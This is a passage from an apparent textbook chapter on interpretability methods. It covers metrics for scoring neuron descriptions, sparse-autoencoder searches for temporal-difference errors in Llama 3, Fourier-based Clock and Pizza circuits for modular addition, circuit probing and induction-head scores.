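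Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU identifies "pet" as the single best description. The weakness of recall matters because perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This measures recall alone, so people who saw only the dog and cat images could reasonably agree that the unit responds to animals.

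### Five scores that combine both kinds of error

Let TP be the number of inputs that activate the unit and show the concept, FN the number that activate the unit without showing the concept, and FP the number that show the concept without activating the unit. Real activations are rarely 0 or 1, so these counts require a cut-off, such as treating the top 5% of activations as active. The table gives the pets unit's values for five scores, calculated from the formulas.

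| Score | Formula | Dog | Cat | Pet | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²) | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 | Undefined |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σcᵢ²) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Σ(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁)Pₜ | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |

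In the formula for correlation, ā and c̄ are the averages of the activations and the labels. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because every image has the same label, so testing that description requires some images without animals.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is useful when the labels are graded, such as a model's confidence that each image shows a dog. The researcher picks a threshold, treats every input with a label at or above it as showing the concept, and calculates the precision and recall. Lowering the threshold step by step raises the recall, and each step adds the gain in recall multiplied by the precision at that step to the area. With yes-or-no labels, there are at most two steps. For "dog", the first step counts only the two dog images, so the recall is 2/3 and the precision is 1. The second counts all six images, which raises the recall to 1 and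 lowers the precision to 1/2. The area is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83.

Some of these scores are closely related. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average from its entries.

Oikarinen and colleagues show that this comparison of two vectors covers the methods in 19 studies, a framework they call NeuronEval. The methods differ in their score, their test inputs, the source of their labels, and whether each label applies to a pixel, a word or a whole input. In an influential 2023 study of language models, for example, Bills and colleagues used a language model to predict a unit's activation on each word from a description of the unit. They then correlated these predictions, which serve as c, with the real activations. Whatever the method, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend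 testing a description on different inputs from those used to write it.

### Removing and adding labels

The pets example suggests a general test for scores. If the labels match a unit well, making them narrower or broader should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues test this in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they change each positive label to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the extra-labels test, they give positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which imitates a description that is too general.

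They ran both tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated units whose activations match the labels exactly. They put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every test.

Only five of the 18 scores compared pass both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Recall and AUC (also called AUROC) fail the extra-labels test. Precision fails the missing-labels test, and so does the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the activation and label agree, fails both tests. So does Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of the values themselves. Two more scores gave inconclusive results.

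Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on exactly ten of 10,000 inputs, and the correct labels match it perfectly. Removing five labels or adding ten wrong ones has these effects:

| Labels | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five removed | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ten added | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

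Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the inputs neither activate the unit nor show the concept, and these count as agreement. AUC is the probability that a random activating input has a higher label than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Adding ten labels affects only ten of the 9,990 non-activating inputs, so a random pair almost never includes one of them and AUC also barely changes. IoU ignores inputs on which both vectors are zero, so it falls by half however rare the concept is. Training encourages sparse autoencoder features to be active on very few inputs, so a search among them is especially prone to this problem.

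Errors in real descriptions are not random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced each concept with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical to those from random changes. This is true of the five passing scores, which passed again, but less so of some others. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating and non-activating inputs, detected none of the random extra labels but 65% of the broader categories, though it still failed.

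Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The test concerns a fairly specific kind of mistake, although many common mistakes are of this kind. For example, the label "cat" is too specific for a unit that responds to both cats and cars, and "bird" is too general for one that responds only to birds in flight.

### Units with a known function

Oikarinen and colleagues then checked which scores identify the right concept when the answer is known. In the last layer of a classifier, each unit stands for a known class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. The measure is itself an AUPRC, so 1 means that every correct pair came first, and guessing gives a result close to 0. These are averages over several image and language settings:

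| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation, half the inputs from top activations | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

The scores that passed the first tests rank highest. Precision is close behind F1 and IoU despite failing one of the tests, probably because most of the wrong concepts here are different classes, not narrower versions of the right one. Correlation and cosine similarity may do better than F1 and IoU because they use the full activations, and no single cut-off suits every unit. Spearman correlation does badly because, for a rare concept, it mostly reflects the order of thousands of low activations unrelated to the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that units in hidden layers may behave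 differently from those in the last layer.

Cosine similarity can change when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, a weakness that its average doesn't show. Adding 1 to all the activations of the pets unit gives 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. The unit still distinguishes pets from other animals just as well, and the next layer could cancel the change by adjusting a constant. But the cosine similarity is now 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal", so the wrong description scores higher. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of a bird classifier's concept units, the result for cosine similarity on the known-function test fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table, or from 0.99 to 0.01 according to their text. No other score changed. They therefore recommend correlation.

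Correlation has to use a fair sample of inputs, though. Some studies save money by taking half of their inputs from a unit's highest activations and the other half at random. In Oikarinen and colleagues' version, each half has 25 inputs. If a unit is active on 1% of inputs, an overly general description that labels twice as many inputs as the correct one mislabels about 1% of the other inputs. The 25 random inputs have only about a 22% chance of including one of these errors. Otherwise, the overly general description gets the same score as the correct one. In the simulations, the score likewise dropped noticeably in only 22.6% of cases. Researchers can still oversample high activations if they correct for it when calculating the correlation.

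### A quantity as the target

Correlation also works when the target is a number that varies from input to input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) searched Meta's language model Llama 3 70B for the temporal-difference error. This quantity comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

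The agent has an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Once it has received a reward r and reached a new state s′, it can calculate how far off the estimate was:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is a small learning rate. This procedure is called Q-learning, and δ is called the temporal-difference error.

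In the study's first task, Llama chooses left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earns nothing. It then chooses left or right again and receives points. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and going right and then left earns 6 points. In the first episode, the error is 0 for the first choice and 6 for the second, which raises the estimate for the second choice to 0.6. If the agent repeats these choices, the error for the first is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, even though that choice still earns nothing. The error for the second is 5.4. Setting γ to 0 gives a "myopic" learner that considers only immediate rewards. Its error for the first choice is always 0, so the two learners provide different targets to search for.

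Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes, and often found the best strategy. Demircan and colleagues fitted several models to its choices. Q-learning predicted the choices better than the myopic model did, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). A model that repeats earlier choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance. The researchers used the fitted Q-learning model's errors, one per choice, as the target series.

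The series depended partly on the activations it was meant to match. Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the last four steps, and they say they chose four because it fitted both Llama's behaviour and its internal representations well. Tuning the target in this way probably makes the match look slightly better than it otherwise would.

To find candidate features, they recorded the residual stream just before each choice in each of Llama's 80 blocks and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each block. The training data included games in which the rewards or the effects of the choices changed halfway through, since surprises produce large errors. The best-matching feature was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the target. Because this is the highest of many correlations, searching an untrained network in the same way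 would help to show how much of it is due to chance.

The second task had a more useful comparison of this kind. Fifty Q-learning agents learned to cross a five-by-five grid, and Llama read a record of their moves and rewards and predicted the next move. The target was now the error of the agent that had produced the record, so it did not depend on a model of Llama's behaviour. Four features in different blocks, all from block 40 onwards, correlated with it at 0.75 or higher. Most blocks matched this target better than they matched the errors of an agent trained on random rewards. The correlations with the myopic error were also high, so it is less clear that the features represent the full temporal-difference error and not just surprise about the latest reward.

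In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk around a network of 15 nodes, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next word. Temporal-difference learning can build a table of how often a walk from one node is likely to visit each of the others in the near future. A simpler learner counts how often each node follows another, and its surprise is higher for rarer transitions. Features in Llama reached an average correlation of 0.60 with the temporal-difference errors and 0.18 with the simpler learner's surprise. The correlations with the two learners' tables were closer, at 0.62 and 0.49 respectively. Comparing against a plausible alternative is more informative than reporting a single correlation, because both targets went through the same search for matching features.

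### Whether Llama uses the matching features

A correlation shows only that Llama's activations contain something like the error. To test whether Llama uses it, Demircan and colleagues set the matching feature in block 34 to zero and replaced the residual stream there with the autoencoder's resulting reconstruction. Llama then earned fewer points in the two-choice task, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning. In the grid task, removing the four matching features together made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while removing control features from the same blocks had very little effect.

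In the third task, removing one feature in block 64 lowered the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. No method could do better than 25%, because each node has four neighbours and the walk picks one at random. After the removal, later features also matched the table of expected visits less well, although features matching the error soon reappeared. Later blocks may have recalculated the error, or other features may already have represented it.

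Demircan and colleagues also pushed the feature in the opposite direction in the two-choice task, which weakened the later correlations with both the error and the Q-values. The preprint describes this as clamping the feature at −10, but the version published in 2025 describes a different operation, scaling the feature by −10.

These experiments are good evidence that the features matter, but the controls are fairly weak. A control feature that barely correlates with the error may also be nearly inactive during the task, in which case setting it to zero would change almost nothing. A control feature with similar activity would be a better comparison. Removing a feature also does not test whether it acts as an error in a learning rule. A stricter test would be an interchange intervention, which would insert the feature's value from a game with a larger or smaller error and check whether Llama's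 later choices shift by the amount Q-learning predicts.

The claim that Llama computes the error is weaker still. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how these representations arise or which parts of the network produce them. They also trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they couldn't use the features from one task to look for the error in another.

### Testing a description on new images

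NeuronEval covers only the relationship between a unit's inputs and its activation. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the relationship between the activation and the network's output equally important, but leave it outside the framework. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* similarly criticises Network Dissection for not testing whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept.

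Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that observing a unit's activations on a fixed set of images is not enough to identify its function. They give two reasons. Networks contain redundant units, and describing their noisy activations attributes a function to them that they do not have. A fixed set of images also covers only some of the possible inputs, so a description may reflect a quirk of those images.

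Their method, SIEVE, first discards units without a clear preference. It keeps a unit only if the ratio of its 99th-percentile activation to its median activation is above a threshold, which they set to 10. It then takes the 20 images that activate the unit most, crops them to the active region and sorts the crops into clusters, because one unit may respond to several things. Finally, it uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to pick two concepts for each cluster from a fixed list.

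SIEVE tests a candidate concept for a unit by using an image generator to make new pictures of the concept. It then calculates the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images did. For one unit in an image classifier, the activation rate was 0.26 for the candidate "small round beards" and 0.98 for another candidate, "curly dense coat". The low rate suggests that "small round beards" was probably wrong.

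The table compares SIEVE with CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP, on the ResNet-50 image classifier. The descriptions from both methods came from the same list of 3,000 common words. The last column shows how similar the descriptions of last-layer units are to the true class names, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Mean activation rate, second-to-last layer | Similarity to the true class, last layer |
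|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.91% | 0.787 |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.87% | 0.766 |
| SIEVE | 86.29% | 0.791 |

The improvement in activation rate is large, but part of it comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the average. They find the mean rate for all the proposed concepts, discard every concept below it and calculate the mean again. If three concepts had rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, this would raise the mean from 60% to 80% without improving any description. Discarding bad descriptions is useful, but the result applies only to the concepts that remain. The 72.87% rate without verification is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect, though it also benefits from leaving out units with no clear preference. On the last layer, where the right answers are known, SIEVE is hardly better than CLIP-Dissect, which reaches 0.794 with the Broden concepts.

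The verification step also depends on the image generator. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 84.40% for a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75.45% for one trained on satellite images, which look very different from typical generated pictures. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell further, from 56.90% to 43.16%.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, the activation rate is precision, because it is the share of inputs showing a concept that activate the unit. It therefore can't detect descriptions that are too specific. Generated pictures of dogs would all activate the pets unit, so "dog" would get a perfect rate. Ji and colleagues present it as an advantage of SIEVE that its descriptions are more specific than those of other methods, such as "short dense coat" instead of "dog". Some of those descriptions may be too specific, and the activation rate can't be used to identify them. Oikarinen and colleagues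 suggest combining precision on generated inputs with recall on existing ones to obtain an F1 score, which would penalise descriptions that are too specific as well as those that are too general.

The verification step that Ji and colleagues call an intervention changes the images rather than directly editing the network's activations. It is a good test of whether a description holds beyond the original images, but neither it nor the filter for units with a clear preference can show that the network uses a unit. To test this, Ji and colleagues removed individual units and measured the accuracy on each class. Removing a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes reduced accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. They present this as an example, report a similar pattern in a second network, and do not include the effect of removal in SIEVE's score.

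## Modular addition, where the target must be stated in trigonometric terms

Gao and colleagues suggested that the linear probe may have failed on Model E because the network uses sines and cosines instead of whole numbers. A 12-hour clock illustrates how badly a search can go if they are right.

Nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 mod 12 is 2. Suppose a network represents the 2 as the angle of an hour hand. Each hour is 30°, so the angle is 60°, and two neurons could hold its cosine (0.5) and sine (0.87). Together these determine the hour exactly. But if a researcher states the target as a whole number from 0 to 11, the best weighted sum of the two neurons accounts for only 63% of its variation. It predicts 1.8 for both 2 and 3, and it predicts 4.5 for 0 and 6.5 for 11 because a smooth wave cannot reproduce the sudden drop from 11 to 0.

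The same linear probe is perfect if its target is the cosine and sine of the angle. A linear classifier with a separate weighted sum for each hour would also work, since the sum for hour c can be cos(30° × (x − c)), which is highest when x is c. The linear readout fails when its target is the hour as a single number.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to calculate (a + b) mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs but took about 10,000 passes through them to become accurate on the rest. Researchers call this kind of delay grokking.

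Nanda and colleagues got the idea of what to look for from the network's weights. The embedding gives each number from 0 to 112 a vector of 128 values, so each position in the vector has 113 values, one per input number. A Fourier transform rewrites those 113 values as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at 56 frequencies, where the waves at frequency k complete k cycles over the 113 numbers. An arbitrary list of 113 values would need all 56 frequencies, but the embedding had significant weight on only six. Five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also mattered in later parts of the network, and Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

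Write w for 2πk/113. If the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb, the network can add the two angles by multiplying:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the clock, 5 has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5, while 9 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is 2 o'clock. No separate step subtracts 12, because the two angles add to 420°, which has the same cosine and sine as 60°.

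The network then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. The proposed logit is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. It equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and since c is fixed for each output, it is a weighted sum of values the network already has.

A single frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. Adding all five frequencies with equal weight widens the gap, with the wrong answer scoring 1.4 and the correct one 5.

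### Scoring the network against the formula

The resulting hypothesis has ten target functions, a cosine and a sine of w(a + b) for each of the five key frequencies. To find matching candidates, Nanda and colleagues started from the weights that connect the 512 feed-forward neurons to the logits. Waves at the key frequencies reproduced these weights to within 0.55% of their size. This approximation gave ten directions in the neurons' activations, one for each target.

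They scored each direction by the fraction of variance explained, which here means the share of the activation's variation that a multiple of the target accounts for. The scores ranged from 93.2% to 98.2%. These are more impressive than similar scores from a probe, because the output weights had already fixed the directions, leaving only a scaling factor to fit.

The scores for individual neurons show only that most of them work at one frequency, not that each represents a + b. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a mixture of sines and cosines at a single frequency, including products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variance. This mixture could also fit cos(wa) + cos(wb), which is not a function of a + b.

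Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these parts by replacing or removing them and measuring the loss (lower is better). Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted mixtures | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
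| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. Edits to the logits show only which parts of the output determine the answer. Removing the ten directions is better evidence about the inside of the network, because that edit is made before the output weights are applied. The improvement from keeping only the predicted parts suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

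Similar structure appears in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) links the frequencies to accuracy by intervening on the weights of a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies a stricter standard to an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. To count as a match, the network must have periodic activations and also combine a factor from a with a factor from b. The attention layer contained the separate factors and the feed-forward layer contained their products, which is evidence of where the network computes the target, not just where it carries it.

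### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure above the Clock and describe another that gives the same answers. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply because its weights depend on the input and scale information that also depends on the input. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add. Both networks placed the numbers on circles.

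The network with constant attention apparently takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 9 is halfway from the centre to the edge, in the direction of 7 (210°). The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 12, but their midpoint is in the opposite direction, towards 1 (30°). Doubling the angle gives both pairs the same direction, since twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is 60° plus a full turn. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can double the angle approximately, because they can produce absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

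The logits for a single frequency are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.5 for 5 and 9 and zero for opposite hours. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. Using several circles with different frequencies largely solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary network reached 100% with three.

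When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, which might have looked like a reasonable match without the Pizza formula for comparison. The two formulas have a correlation of about 0.9, so a network that follows one will also match the other fairly well.

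The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network. It could have explained only about 81% if the logits had followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the result favours the Clock, at least as a description of the output.

Zhong and colleagues also built two measures that do not require fitting either formula. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. Write Q for the logit of answer c, and E_a and E_b for the embeddings:

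s = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

The Pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings first, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, and s is 1. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It groups them by a − b, then divides the average standard deviation within the groups by the standard deviation across all of them. A value near 0 means these logits depend almost entirely on a − b, as the Pizza algorithm's extra factor predicts.

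| Measure | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They also trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. The learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more ordinary, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before it changed.

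Many networks fit neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 12% or less of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

### Whether the two are one algorithm

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that networks with constant and ordinary attention learn the same algorithm. They downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network trained by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the feed-forward neurons by frequency and examined the values entering one group in each network. In both networks the values formed a filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle gives, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.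 If attention had already added the angles, the values would have formed a ring, with all input pairs that have the same sum at the same point.

In their explanation, each neuron receives roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with fixed shifts φ and ψ. A group of neurons produces a disc if φ and ψ are equal within each neuron, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which takes four dimensions, if they are unrelated. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two shifts were nearly equal with either kind of attention. The torus appeared in networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

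They also recalculated gradient symmetricity on every combination of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used 100 chosen at random. Neither measure always distinguished constant attention from ordinary attention.

The two kinds of network still differ. On a statistic that measures the gap between two distributions, where zero means no gap, they were 0.21 apart for distance irrelevance and 0.78 apart for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the distance small in their text, but label the larger figure a very strong difference in their table. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a term that depends on a + b, which requires multiplication. Ordinary attention therefore seems to add some multiplication to a method that otherwise resembles the Pizza. A pure Clock may be rare, but the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured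 is probably real.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, unify the two at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use this way. But a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a set of evenly spaced answers, which is a blurred version of "all numbers that leave a remainder of 3". Several frequencies together single out one answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fitted this prediction well.

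This account deliberately leaves open whether a Clock or a Pizza produces the waves, so it is too general to serve as the target of a search for a particular location. A usable target has to say what each stage should contain:

| Stage | Values to look for at each frequency |
|---|---|
| Input to the feed-forward neurons | cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb) |
| Directions read by the output weights | cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), possibly scaled by \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| |
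| Logits | cos(w(a + b − c)), possibly with the same scaling |

The result of a linear probe depends heavily on the stage at which it is applied. Over all pairs of inputs, cos(w(a + b)) is uncorrelated with both values in the top row. If the input to the neurons is a perfect disc, a linear probe for the angle sum will explain none of its variation at that stage, even though the next step produces a good approximation of it.

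A search can also target the weights, which requires no test inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a trained network has a single active frequency, and that the shift of its output wave is twice the shift of its input wave. This fits the Pizza's doubling of the angle. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task does not always learn a single frequency, so a search should test for this pattern rather than assume it.

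### Multiplication needs different waves

Trigonometric targets can also be in the wrong form. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measures how few frequencies dominate a network's weights. This measure tracks progress on modular addition well, but multiplication needed another, based on whether the waves are mostly sines or mostly cosines. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that earlier work on multiplication had found weight on all frequencies and no clear sparse structure.

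The problem may be the order in which the Fourier transform takes the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime therefore amounts to adding exponents, and the natural waves to use are functions of the exponent rather than the number. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses waves of this kind to analyse a transformer trained to multiply.

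### Searching the weights for an intermediate value

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces a search that doesn't require a formula for how the network encodes a value. The researcher only labels each input with the value of the hypothesised variable, and the method searches over subsets of the weights in one attention or feed-forward block.

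Circuit probing freezes the network and learns a mask that switches each neuron in the block on or off. Training adjusts the mask so that inputs produce outputs that point in similar directions if they share a label and in different directions if they don't. A penalty keeps the number of neurons left on small. To score the result, Lepori and colleagues store one output for each label, then give every new input the label of the closest stored output.

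On the clock, this method would accept a circular encoding without anyone having to specify cosines, because the twelve hours point in twelve directions. It would work less well on the Pizza's midpoints, since pairs with the same sum can point in opposite directions. Once the network has doubled the angle, the method would score a single circle the same whether it came from a Clock or a Pizza, because the score ignores length.

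Lepori and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer that calculates (a² − b²) mod 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply a + b by a − b. A second network calculated (a² + b) mod 113, which does not require b². The table shows how often each method recovered a variable from the attention block.

| Network's task | Variable | Circuit probing | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
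|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² − b² | a² | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| a² − b² | −b² | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| a² − b² | a + b | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| a² − b² | a − b | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| a² + b | b² | 54.9% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods indicate that the network for a² − b² squares the numbers separately, but their results differ for b² in the other network. That network needs b, and a probe that recognises b can memorise its square, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised random tags. Circuit probing instead has to find weights that group numbers with the same square, such as 2 and 111, which both give 4. It scores 54.9%, close to the 50% it would score by recognising b alone. That score would be 50% because one of the two numbers for each square supplies the stored output.

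During training, the linear and non-linear probes could read a² in the second network almost from the start, whereas circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and exceeded 90% before pass 10,000. The network itself became nearly perfect only around pass 17,500.

After a search, Lepori and colleagues switch off the selected weights to test whether the network depends on them. In the network for a² − b², switching off the subset found for either square reduced accuracy from 100% to about 1%. However, each subset contained about 53% of the block's parameters, and removing half of a block could plausibly destroy almost any ability. Removing the subset found for b² also ruined accuracy in the network for a² + b, even though that subset had failed to compute b². A drop in accuracy is therefore informative only if the subset also computes its target well.

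A network that performs two tasks provided a more specific test. Both tasks use a mod 29, but one also uses b mod 31 and the other c mod 23. Removing the weights for a mod 29 reduced accuracy to about 4% on both tasks. Removing those for b mod 31 reduced it to 3.2% on the task that uses b mod 31 and 28.1% on the other. Removing those for c mod 23 reduced it to 4.8% on the task that uses c mod 23 and 48% on the other. The weights are therefore partly separate, although the last two removals also did considerable damage to the task that should not have needed the removed weights. A common alternative, erasing all linearly readable information about a variable, showed no separation, with accuracy below 5% on both tasks whichever variable was erased.

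Lepori and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, looking for the weights that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Removing the subset they found in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Removing random subsets with the same number of neurons had no such effect. The arithmetic results lack this control. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they did not find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, but they warn that such a failure does not prove that a model does not compute the variable. Circuit probing also cannot yet replace one value of a variable with another, because nobody knows how the circuits in a block combine to produce its output.

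## Finding attention heads by their attention patterns and their weights

An attention head has separate weights for where it attends (the query and key weights) and what it adds to the residual stream (the value and output weights). A claim about a head's role therefore has two parts, one about where it attends and one about what it adds. Researchers can score how well a head fits some of these claims by running the network on chosen inputs, and others from the weights alone.

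### Prefix matching on a repeated sequence

The best-known type of attention head is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an induction head attends to "Smith", the token that followed "Mary" last time, and makes the model more likely to predict "Smith" again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Smith" contains the information that "Mary" came before it.

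*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens that repeat in the same order. Only the repetition predicts the next token in such a sequence, whereas in ordinary text a head might attend to "Smith" merely because it is a plausible next word.

A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it pays from each repeated token to the token that followed that token's earlier copy. The table shows the calculation for a made-up head on the sequence A B C A B C.

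| Current token | Token that followed it last time | The head's attention to that token | Attention if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, position 4 | B, position 2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| B, position 5 | C, position 3 | 0.7 | 1/5 |
| C, position 6 | A, position 4 | 0.6 | 1/6 |

The head's score is 0.7, while a head that spreads its attention evenly would get about 0.21. A head that always attends to the previous token gets 0, as does one that attends to the earlier copy of the current token. (The wording in Olsson and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which neighbour of the earlier copy counts, but they also describe it as the token that induction suggests will come next.)

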